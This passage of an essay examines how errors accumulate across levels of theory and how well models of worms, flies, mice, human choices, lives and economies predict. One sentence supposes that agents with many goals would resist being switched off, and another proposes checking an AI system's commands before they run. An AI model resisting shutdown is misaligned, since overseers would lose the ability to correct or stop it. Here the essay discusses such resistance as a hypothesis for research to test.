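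But cryptographers design their systems to fit the theory, whereas engineers train neural networks without a theory of agency. *Something like realism about rationality* suggests adding a fourth premise to Shah's case, that even a precise theory may not support many further levels if people apply it to AI systems they didn't build from it. This seems to me the hardest objection for Kosoy to answer, because it would apply even if she found the theory she wants.

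### How errors build up

Suppose a conclusion depends on five levels of theory, each right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

| Chance that each level is right | 2 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels | 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

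Whether the levels fail independently matters much less than how reliable each one is, which is why Shah puts so much weight on precision. If each of five levels is right 95% of the time, all five are right at once at least 75% of the time, if no two ever fail together, and at most 95%, if they always fail together.

Theories are usually somewhat inaccurate, not simply right or wrong, so the result also depends on how sensitive each level is to errors from below. If each of five levels adds an error of 1% and doubles any error from the level below, the final error is 31%. If each level passes on the error from below unchanged, the final error is 5%. If each level halves it, the final error stays below 2% however many levels are added.

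Shah's first premise therefore holds for some hierarchies but not others. In 1824, Sadi Carnot worked out that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. He wrongly thought heat was an indestructible fluid, but his result survived because it hardly depended on what heat is. Universality in magnets and the "sloppy" parameters described in the second section are other cases where mistakes at a lower level barely affect the level above.

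Theories of choice contain at least one case of the opposite kind. In an example from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, a man is indifferent between two cups of coffee that differ by one grain of sugar, because he can't taste the difference. The rule that if he is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, then he is indifferent between A and C is nearly true. But someone who applied it hundreds of thousands of times, adding a grain each time, would conclude that he is indifferent between black coffee and syrup. Each step is logically valid, but the conclusion is false because of the small error in the rule.

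Errors also stop accumulating wherever people can test the higher level directly. A psychologist who measures how fast people forget lists of words needs no theory of neurons, so a mistake in neuroscience won't invalidate her results. The multiplication in the table applies to conclusions derived through several levels without checking any of them. Predictions about AI systems that don't exist yet are often derived this way.

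### How digital hardware stops the build-up

Computers have far more layers than the table seems to allow, because each stage of a circuit cleans up its signal. Suppose a wire carries 0 volts for a 0 and 1 volt for a 1, and every stage adds random noise of about 0.05 volts. If each stage passed on its input without cleaning it up, the noise after 100 stages would be about 0.5 volts. A receiver that reads anything above 0.5 volts as a 1 would then misread about one signal in six.

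A digital gate outputs a 0 or 1 depending on whether its input is above or below half a volt, so each stage removes small errors instead of passing them on. An error requires a single disturbance at least ten times the usual size. If the noise follows a bell curve, the chance of even one such disturbance in 100 stages is below one in 10²¹.

Relatedly, Filan pointed out that some transistors can fail without stopping a computer because the layers above allow for it. Designers can run three copies of a component and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time, and five such levels are all correct 96% of the time, compared with 77% without the extra copies. This doesn't help if all three copies make the same mistake, so three economists who learned the same theory from the same textbook aren't much more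 reliable than one.

### Whether minds and institutions do the same

Parts of the brain restore signals to something like a standard value. A nerve impulse is roughly all-or-nothing, and the nerve fibre regenerates it along the way, so it reaches the far end as strong as it began. But the junctions between neurons often fail to pass an impulse on, and the timing of impulses varies continuously. Neuroscientists know of no general mechanism that returns a thought or a wish to the nearest of a few standard values.

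Written language lets copyists correct many of the errors they find. A copyist who sees "hause" in a smudged manuscript writes "house", so the next copyist starts from the correct word. A text can therefore be copied hundreds of times and remain almost unchanged. If each person paraphrases it instead, nothing corrects the small changes in meaning, and the meaning drifts.

Institutions use written rules, ballots and accounts for much the same reason. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records every payment once as a debit and once as a credit, so if the totals differ, she knows there is a mistake. The method misses a payment that she left out entirely. Courts turn uncertain evidence into a verdict of guilty or not guilty, but this doesn't necessarily remove errors. Digital gates can round a signal to the nearest valid value because that value is almost always the right one. In a borderline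 trial, the verdict that best fits the evidence may be wrong, and everyone who relies on it afterwards inherits the error, though an appeal may correct it.

Where people keep to discrete rules, outsiders can predict part of their behaviour precisely without knowing anything about their brains. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can say, almost without error, which moves a tournament player might make next, but not which of thirty legal moves she will choose. Similarly, someone with a tax table can predict what a clerk will charge on a given income, but not whether parliament will change the table. Minds and institutions therefore contain levels that can support others, but these levels cover only what the rules settle, whereas theories of agency are mostly about the choices that rules leave open.

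AI systems run on digital hardware, so their lowest levels are extremely reliable. But the concepts and goals that a neural network learns are patterns in long lists of numbers, and no designer has given these patterns fixed values to return to after small errors. A later section covers interpretability research on whether training produces such values anyway.

### Ammann and Habryka on complex-systems research

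Complex-systems researchers apply the same mathematical tools to minds, markets and organisms, so if the three share principles, these researchers are the most likely to have found them. Habryka and Ammann (2023), in *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, debated how much this approach has achieved. Nora Ammann cofounded PIBBSS, a research initiative on intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, and Oliver Habryka runs the online forum LessWrong.

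Habryka's complaint was "Where are the wins?" He had several times worked hard to understand papers in the field and decided that they had no real substance. He also wanted to know what the field's "epistemic ratchet" was, meaning the method by which each result lets the next researcher go further. Shah asked a similar question about a theory rather than a field.

Ammann agreed that much work under the label has little substance, and that visible successes are fewer than she would have predicted, which made her somewhat less optimistic. She suggested that the mainstream may absorb successful ideas without crediting the field. Her main example was complexity economics, which drops the assumptions that people are perfectly rational and alike and that markets are in equilibrium. She thought it had had some success in modelling financial crises. She said the test is how much predictive power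 each complication adds relative to the extra work it requires.

One example in the dialogue favoured the field. Habryka read on Wikipedia that an index of economic complexity predicts countries' growth 5 to 20 times better than standard measures of governance, competitiveness and education. He guessed that someone had rigged the comparison. After a quick search, he found a favourable article from Our World in Data and no rebuttal, and he admitted that there was something to it. But this is one index that forecasts one quantity, and neither participant named a further theory built on it.

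Ammann also distinguished systems that buffer themselves against disturbances from systems in which a small accident can send events down a path that is very hard to leave. A developing organism is of the first kind when it grows into a normal adult despite small accidents. She expects the history of societies and economies to be mostly of the second kind. If she is right, social theorists have to deal with errors that are multiplied by a factor above one more often than embryologists do.

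Habryka suggested training large neural networks on data about complicated systems and using them as predictors, without waiting for a theory. This could give good forecasts at one level, but a predictor that nobody understands provides little basis for anything except more predictions of the same sort. Ammann mentioned a plan in which language models write formal models of the world and human experts check them line by line. She considered the checking essential. It would keep errors from accumulating along a chain of models, roughly as digital gates do along a chain of signals.

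### Theories of agency and real AI systems

The search for a mathematical theory of agents is now called agent foundations. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares it to the theory of computation, much of which mathematicians worked out before anyone built a modern computer. Altair says he can't experiment on powerful agents because they don't exist yet, and that after more than three years he still has no theory ready to check.

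An anonymous commenter replied that people and current AI models are both somewhat agent-like, and that a theory that describes neither is unlikely to fit the first powerful AI systems. The commenter also suspected that computation is unusual in having such a neat theory. Another commenter, aysja, answered that thought alone has produced many basic scientific concepts, such as relativity and information theory. Both have a point, but engineers built computers to match Turing's abstract machine, whereas nobody is building AI systems to match a theory of agency.

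Altair's readers produced one modest test. Solomonoff induction is an idealised way to predict any sequence, and it gives more weight to sequences that short programs can generate. Cole Wyeth predicted that language models would do reasonably well at this kind of prediction without special training. He reported that they apparently do, but called the evidence very loose. By Shah's count, Wyeth's prediction is one level above the theory, where Shah would expect a rough theory to be useful.

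Ngo has since changed his mind. In an autumn 2025 comment on the same essay, he wrote that he now holds something very close to what he had called rationality realism, and that researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He had been a well-informed critic of rationality realism, but he gave no argument in the comment for why others should adopt it.

In the original thread, Demski distinguished two things people might want a theory of rationality to help them do: build an agent from the ground up, and predict in broad terms what an agent will do before anyone runs it. He expected a theory that achieved the first to help with the second only approximately. Broad predictions are already useful if researchers treat them as hypotheses. For example, a theory might imply that agents with many different goals will resist being switched off, and researchers could test this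 on current models. The result would be good evidence about those models and weaker evidence about much more capable ones.

A guarantee about a system that nobody has built is far more demanding, because every step from the theory to the system has to be extremely reliable and nobody can check the last step. No theory of agency is close to meeting this standard. Engineers could make the problem easier by building some discreteness into the system. For example, they could let an AI system act only through a short list of commands and check each command before it runs. They could then reason precisely about which commands the system can issue, as with legal moves in chess, but they would still need some other way to find out what it will try to do with them.

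## How well brains and people have been approximated

Scientists have working models of parts of several nervous systems and of some human behaviour, but nobody has derived a person's choices from a theory of agency or a map of the brain. The models range from simulations of individual neurons to a language model that predicts choices in psychology experiments. Researchers have tested the main ones on data they didn't use to build them, which gives a fair idea of their accuracy.

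### The worm's wiring

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a largely complete map of their connections, called a connectome, since the 1980s. If a connectome were enough to predict what a nervous system does, this worm should be the easiest case.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested this on 113 live worms. They used light to activate one neuron at a time and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment with a model that took connection strengths from the connectome and used gene expression to infer whether each connection excites or inhibits.

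Pairs with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger real one. But the overall R² was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. The group then adjusted the strengths and signs of the mapped connections to fit the measurements, without adding new ones. The fit improved but was still poor.

One reason is that a neuron can also signal to cells it isn't wired to, by releasing chemicals that drift to them. For example, activating the neuron RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would not respond. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of signalling, those responses shrank or vanished, and the connectome predicted the mutants' activity somewhat better than that of normal worms. The wiring leaves out some of what determines a neuron's next state, so it is not a closed level.

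Randi and colleagues built another, coarser simulation from the measured responses, each of which combines every route from one neuron to another, including routes outside the wiring. It predicted which neurons tend to be active together without stimulation better than the anatomical model did. But the worms were immobilised, and the strain used for the measurements is much less active than normal worms, so the result is weak evidence about a worm that is crawling around.

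More recent simulations of the worm still have large gaps. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes an organism-scale simulation that models only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* uses a simulation that omits signalling outside synapses.

### Fruit-fly models built on the connectome

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues had more success with part of the fruit fly's visual system because they combined its wiring with knowledge of what the circuit does. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring doesn't show how fast each neuron reacts, its resting voltage or the strength of a single synapse. The group assumed that neurons of the same type share a reaction speed and resting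 voltage, and that connections between the same two types share a synapse strength. This cut the number of unknowns from over a million to 734. They then trained the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of real neurons.

They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established for 32 cell types whether they respond more strongly to brightening or to darkening, and the median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly picked out two well-known groups of motion-detecting cells, T4 and T5. To see which information mattered, the group removed some of it:

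| Version of the model | Quality of its predictions |
|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained on motion | good for both brightness and motion |
| Full wiring, random values for the unknowns | good for brightness, poor for motion |
| Only which cell types connect, trained on motion | poor |
| T4's four subtypes merged, and T5's likewise | as good as the full model |
| All types merged into excitatory, inhibitory and mixed | about as poor as with random values |

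The model could drop some distinctions between cell types without any loss, but others were essential. Merging types reduced only the number of parameters, since the model still tracked the state of every neuron.

The wiring and the task together did not fully determine how the model's cells behaved. Real T4c cells, one of the T4 subtypes, respond to upward motion. Among the 50 trained versions of the model, T4c cells preferred upward motion in some, preferred downward motion in others and had no preference in the rest. The average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group had the lowest error by only a tiny margin. Measuring the preference of real T4c cells is enough to identify the correct group, and it also shows how two other cell types that feed into T4c respond to light. *FlyHack* (2026) examines how far conclusions about this model's mechanisms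 depend on which trained version a researcher studies.

Wiring alone doesn't determine what a circuit does. Suppose, for example, that a neuron excites itself through a connection of strength 0.5 and multiplies its input by an unknown gain. With a gain of 1, its activity halves at every step and soon dies away. With a gain of 2, the activity persists indefinitely, so the neuron could serve as a memory. The wiring is the same in both cases, but a brief recording of the neuron's activity would distinguish the two cases.

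Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many such recordings a modeller needs. They used pairs of simulated networks. In each pair, a "teacher" stood in for the brain, and a "student" had the teacher's wiring but not its gains or other single-neuron values. They adjusted the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest. Two of the teachers had the wiring of real fly circuits, one for movement and one for sense of direction.

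Recordings from a few neurons let the student predict the others well above chance, but only if it had the right wiring. The number of recorded neurons needed depends on how many independent patterns the network's activity contains, not on how many neurons it has. A million neurons that produce only mixtures of ten patterns should therefore need no more recordings than a thousand neurons that do the same. This is encouraging for modeling large brains, but the teachers were simulations. A real brain may depend on things missing from both the wiring and the student's equations, as the worm's does.

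Researchers have also simulated nearly the whole fly brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* describes a model with 127,400 highly simplified neurons and over 50 million connections. According to *Connectomes*, a review, this kind of simulation is "a twin of the wiring" and can predict the activity of populations of neurons, but not of single cells. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), researchers kept the fly's wiring and trained the strengths of the connections so that the network could do sums such as 38 + 45. Flies don't need to do arithmetic, so the experiment shows that the wiring alone leaves much of what the network can do undetermined.

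A model of the fly brain also gives some support to Herbert Simon's idea of near-decomposability. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* reports that in a linear model based on the brain's wiring, activity splits into small, largely independent circuits. Stimulating one has little effect on neurons outside it, even though short paths connect almost any two neurons in the brain. Experimenters still have to test these predictions in living flies.

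### A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

Modellers can also ignore the wiring and learn directly from recordings. For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. They trained an artificial neural network on over 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice as they watched videos. The network predicts each recorded neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's eye movements, running and pupil size. The group then froze the main part of the network and fitted only the rest to new mice.

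The model's score for each neuron was the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by an estimate of the best correlation a perfect model could achieve given the noise. With less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse, the median score on new videos was above 0.65. Squaring 0.65 shows that the model predicted about 42% of the variation that a perfect model could. Models trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour of data to do as well.

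The group also tested the model on five kinds of image it had not been trained on, including still photographs, flashing dots and drifting striped patches. Using recordings from a new mouse as it watched 16 minutes of ordinary video, the model scored above 0.55 on the striped patches. It could also estimate the pattern angle a neuron prefers. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the median difference from the measured angle was 4 degrees.

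This is good evidence that a model can learn general features of how the visual cortex responds, beyond the videos it was trained on. But the mice were watching passively with their heads fixed, and the median neuron's score of 0.65 means the model missed more than half of the predictable variation. The study also didn't test whether the visual cortex is a closed level, because the model predicts activity from what the mouse sees and does, not from the cortex's previous state. The model can't predict when the mouse will run, because running is one of its inputs.

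### Predicting people's choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, modeled people's choices without simulating the brain's neurons. They collected over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote out each person's session as text. They then fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur.

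They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised models from psychology, such as models of how people learn from rewards. The table converts their scores into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model assigned to the response a person made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
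| Three options, after similar tasks with two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments, though usually by a modest margin. Its lead in the three-option task was large partly because the competing model was weak, as its settings came from a two-option experiment.

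Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur through some experiments from start to finish, feeding its own choices back into it. In one learning task, different runs produced a mix of strategies similar to that of the human participants. This is type prediction (which strategies people use) rather than token prediction (what a particular person will do). Most of the participants in Centaur's data came from rich Western countries, and the model doesn't use information about a person's age or personality.

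The main criticism is that Centaur predicts choices without modelling the mind that makes them. It predicts a person's next choice from the full text of everything they have done so far in the experiment, which no participant could remember word for word. It may therefore do well by continuing patterns in the choices, whatever mental process caused them. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicts brain scans better than Llama's does, but the difference was tiny in a study of people reading sentences. A correlation with brain scans also doesn't show that Centaur works the way a brain does. Binz and colleagues accept that they still have to turn the model into a theory.

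The criticism matters less for forecasting experiments like those in the training data than for forecasting unfamiliar situations, where a forecaster needs some reason to expect the patterns to continue.

Researchers can also use Centaur to find a simpler theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each one positively. Some experts were more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, produced the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

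Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the score fell to 71.7. This one-sentence rule matched Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters, though only in one small experiment.

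### Testing neuroscience on a microchip

If neuroscientists haven't found simple levels in the brain, it may be because there are none or because their methods can't detect them. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on a chip whose levels engineers already know, the MOS 6502. It has 3,510 transistors and was used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. They analysed a simulation of every transistor as the chip started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

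They use three levels of analysis, associated with the neuroscientist David Marr, to explain what it would mean to understand the chip. The computational level is the problem that a system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementation level is the physical machinery that carries it out. Part of the chip, for example, solves the problem of adding two numbers. Its procedure is to add them digit by digit in binary, carrying where necessary, and its machinery is a set of transistors. Each of Marr's levels describes a different aspect of the system, so they are not successive approximations. Somebody could know the position of every transistor without realising that the circuit adds numbers.

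Jonas and Kording first removed one transistor at a time from the chip, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. For some of the rest, removal stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs such as helping to add numbers, but a researcher might conclude from this result that the chip has a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

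Other methods were also misleading. The activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these explained little about how the chip processes information. A method that tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's found some real influences and missed others. The most successful analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these closely matched two real macro-variables, the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But the six patterns explain much less about how the chip works than an engineering student learns.

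The chip has useful levels, because engineers designed it with them, yet the standard methods missed most of them even with complete data. The failure of similar methods to find clear levels in the brain is therefore only weak evidence that the brain has none. The study doesn't show that the brain has such levels either, because nobody designed the brain. Jonas and Kording accept that their experiment was limited. They studied only the start-up of three games, and removing transistors might have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

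Lappalainen and colleagues had an advantage over someone studying an unfamiliar chip because they already knew a problem that the fly's circuit solves. In Marr's terms, they supplied the computational level and much of the implementation, and used training to look for the procedure in between.

### Whether the models connect, and whether detail helps

Useful models now exist of some small circuits, of how the mouse's visual cortex responds to images, and of human choices in simple experiments. A few results link neighbouring levels. Wang and colleagues' model learns a list of numbers for each neuron that summarises how the neuron responds to images. They used these lists to sort neurons into 11 anatomical types and were right 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance, although the model was given no anatomical data. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control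 in Fruit Fly* (2026) connects wiring to behaviour by building the fly's connectome into the controller of a simulated body. But these links are partial, and none of them derives predictions like Centaur's from a model of neurons.

More detail has helped with some predictions of neural activity but not others. *Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces* compares two simple models of how similarly neurons in the cortex behave. The model based on a compressed version of the wiring accounted for 68% of the variation, while the one based on the full wiring accounted for 56%. The discarded detail may still affect neural activity, since a simple model may be unable to use it.

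Detail may matter more when a model is used to predict the effects of an intervention. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues studied the effects of using light to change the activity of chosen neurons in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*. Adding some biological features to their network, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, improved its predictions in simulated data and data from mice.

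There is much less evidence about whether neural detail improves predictions of behaviour. The tests of Centaur can't settle this question for humans, because Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with psychological and statistical models, not with a simulation of the brain.

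## How well societies and institutions have been approximated

Researchers can test the value of extra detail more easily for people's lives than for their brains, because they can describe the same person with four facts or with thousands and compare the resulting predictions. So far, using thousands of facts has produced only slightly better predictions than using four. Predictions about large groups can be much more accurate, but only if the errors about individuals cancel out. In economies these errors often don't cancel out, and they may do so even less in institutions where many participants are copies of one AI system.

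### Predicting individual lives

The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to predict data that the study had collected at age 15 but not yet released. The 160 teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. They predicted six outcomes for the other half: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether it faced eviction, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training.

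The organisers scored each entry with R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple benchmark predicted almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. It used four variables: the mother's race, her education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

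The teams used a wide range of methods but made much the same mistakes. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, so combining entries barely helped. All the teams did badly on the same families, mostly those with unusual results, such as a child with very high or very low grades. When models with different designs agree, the reason may therefore just be that they all lack the same information.

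*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock et al., 2024) divides prediction error into two parts. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people whose recorded facts are identical. Learning error is the gap between a model's prediction and the true average for those people. Suppose children with a certain record have an average grade of 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and a model predicts 2.8. Its expected squared error is 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40. A model that predicted the true average of 3.0 would still have an expected squared error of 0.36.

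To find out what the data had missed, the group interviewed 40 of the families. One girl, whom they call Bella, did much worse at school than her early childhood suggested. Her father had died after the last predictors were collected, and her mother had become depressed. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade of 3.15 and an actual grade of 1.75. He went to school online, and during the one term that counted towards the grade he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. Other causes were present early enough to be recorded, but the survey didn't cover them. An elderly neighbour got one girl ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble. Another girl had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the most negative option available, but it was far too mild to describe their relationship.

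A finer description can predict worse than a rough one when there are too few people to learn it from. Adding variables reduces irreducible error, but it also gives a model more to learn. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a linear model with 1,000 variables and all their pairwise interactions has 500,500 parameters, and the contest supplied only 2,121 families with known grades. Data on more families would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged.

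Several newer studies have found similar results. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) applied one automated procedure to hundreds of life outcomes. Most types of outcome were hard to predict, and machine learning improved little on a simple method. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports a contest to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Researchers could use national registers or a much smaller survey that asked people about their values, relationships and plans for children. Births were hard to predict with either, even though the registers cover the whole population, and advanced models did no better than traditional ones.

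*LifeSentence* (2026) is more encouraging. It adapts a language model to survey records from about 65,000 people, and it beat traditional models across a set of 18 tasks. But a model can beat weak competitors and still be inaccurate. Some outcomes are also easier to predict than others. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (Breen and Seltzer, 2026) reports that another group used about 4,000 variables to predict people's socioeconomic status in midlife with an R² of 0.5. "Irreducible" error is irreducible only for a given set of variables, so these results don't show that what the models failed to predict is due to chance.

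### Groups and individuals

Breen and Seltzer's study shows that characteristics associated with clear differences between group averages can be poor predictors of individual outcomes. They used 1940 census records to predict the lifespans of 121,000 American men who were born in 1910 and died between the ages of 64 and 95. Men with college degrees lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only elementary schooling. Yet the best model, which used education, income, race, occupation and other facts, had an R² of 0.013. If lifespans typically differed from the average by seven years, the model would reduce the typical error to about 6.95 years.

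Averaging shrinks independent differences between people by a factor of the square root of the number of people. If individual men's lifespans vary by seven years, the average for 10,000 men varies by only 0.07 years, so a three-year gap between two such groups is unmistakable. Actuaries can therefore price life insurance without knowing when any customer will die.

The calculation assumes that one man's death is independent of another's. A new epidemic or a cure for heart disease would change the death rate across the whole group, and using a larger group would not reduce the resulting error. Large groups are therefore not always predictable.

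### Economies that don't average out

When economists describe millions of households with a few totals, they face a version of this difficulty called the aggregation problem. Suppose poorer households spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and richer ones spend 50 cents. If national income rises by $1 billion, spending could rise by anywhere from $500 million to $900 million, depending on who gets the money. So total income is not enough to predict total spending. Tracking the income of each group separately would solve the problem in this example, just as splitting a merged state repaired the model of workers in the first section.

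Large firms cause a different problem. If an economy had a million equal firms, each with independent ups and downs of 10% a year, its total output would vary by only 0.01%. But if a single firm produces 5% of everything, a 10% swing in its output moves the total by 0.5%. In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Xavier Gabaix (2011) showed that with a realistic mix of a few giants and very many small firms, variation in total output falls roughly in proportion to 1/ln N as the number of firms N grows, instead of 1/√N. Going from a thousand firms to a million then halves the variation, whereas with equal firms it would fall by a factor of 32. Gabaix estimated that shocks to the 100 largest American firms explain about a third of the variation in the country's growth.

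This suggests that a forecaster should add detail selectively, because modeling a hundred well-chosen firms may help more than modeling the next million. But Gabaix was explaining past growth, and a forecaster would still have to predict what will happen to those firms.

Economists have a poor record of forecasting recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters usually realised that a recession year would differ from other years, but they badly underestimated the recession until the year was almost over. Private and official forecasts were nearly identical, so they shared the same errors, as the teams in the Fragile Families contest had. For recessions at least, this supports Hayek's doubt that economists could narrow their predictions very far.

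*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a far more detailed model forecasts better. An agent-based model simulates individual people and firms that follow fairly simple rules and affect one another. This one represents the Austrian economy with millions of agents in every sector, using data from the census, national accounts and business surveys. The paper compares its forecasts with those of two standard kinds of model. One extrapolates from past movements in a few totals, and the other uses equations for typical households and firms that plan ahead.

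The agent-based model could compete with both of the smaller models, which the group says no earlier agent-based model had done. But its millions of agents forecast the main economic totals only about as well as a handful of equations. The detail was more useful for questions that the small models can't answer, such as how a COVID-19 lockdown would affect each industry.

Two years before that result, Polhill, Hare and colleagues tried to explain in *Using Agent-Based Models for Prediction in Complex and Wicked Systems* (2021) why agent-based models predict so badly. They noted that nobody had yet answered a public call for documented examples of models that predict useful aspects of complex social systems.

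They don't think complexity is the main obstacle. Someone who has several complete rows produced by rule 110, the universal cellular automaton from the third section, can find the rule by trying all 256 elementary rules. A society has far too many possible models to search, but the number is still finite as they set up the problem. They call prediction intractable, meaning it takes too much computing, but not undecidable.

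Polhill and colleagues see novelty as a greater obstacle. Societies produce kinds of people, products and institutions that earlier data don't contain, and the group remarks that nobody could learn about smartphones from the works of Shakespeare. In a thought experiment, several simple computers write symbols on a shared tape. An observer might work out the rules for all the symbols seen so far, but if the computers later start using new symbols, she can't work out the rules for those from her records. The group concludes that prediction beyond the short term is futile in such systems.

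That conclusion follows only if the future no longer depends on anything in the old data. People with smartphones still commute and pay rent, and the number of 70-year-olds in 2040 depends mostly on how many people are already in their fifties. Novelty therefore ruins some long forecasts while hardly affecting others. Polhill and colleagues themselves suggest using models of the present system to detect when reality starts to depart from them.

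### When people respond to the model

Societies can also change because somebody has modelled them, an effect called reflexivity. The economist Robert Lucas gave the best-known example in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He argued that the statistical relations in economic models depend on people's expectations, which a new policy changes.

Suppose that unemployment in some country is always 6% minus the gap between actual and expected inflation, because firms hire more workers when they mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own products. For years, inflation has varied at random between 1% and 3%, and everyone has expected 2%. An economist who looks only at inflation and unemployment finds that unemployment has always equaled 8% minus inflation. On her advice, the government raises inflation to 5% to bring unemployment down to 3%.

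| Period | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Economist's forecast of unemployment | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past year with low inflation | 2% | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Past year with high inflation | 2% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| First year of the new policy | 2% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Later years | 5% | 5% | 3% | 6% |

The policy works for a year. Then people come to expect 5% inflation, and unemployment returns to 6% while inflation stays high. More data from the old period would not have helped the economist predict this, because expected inflation never changed during that period.

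The relation that includes expectations holds in every row of the table. Inflation and unemployment alone don't form a closed level in the first section's sense, but adding expectations closes it. Partly in response to Lucas, economists developed the models in which households and firms plan ahead, hoping that people's preferences would stay the same when policy changed. Real expectations are harder to measure than those in the example, and the way people form them may change too.

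Reflexivity doesn't always make a forecast wrong. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a formal account of predictions that influence what they predict. Let θ stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results once people use the model with those settings. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a case z. The settings θ* are performatively stable if

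θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ*).

A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data does not change it.

The condition for reaching such a model by repeated retraining is ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the settings change, γ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum, and β measures how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data and settings. If the condition holds, each round of retraining changes the model less than the round before.

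Suppose an app forecasts the delay on a road. Without a forecast the delay would be 30 minutes, but each minute of forecast delay keeps enough drivers away to cut the actual delay by half a minute. If the app announces 30 minutes, the delay is 15. If it then announces 15, the delay is 22.5, and if it announces 22.5, the delay is 18.75. If the app keeps announcing the latest delay, its forecasts converge on 20 minutes, the only forecast that comes true. Here ε is 0.5, below the limit γ/β, which is 1 for squared error.

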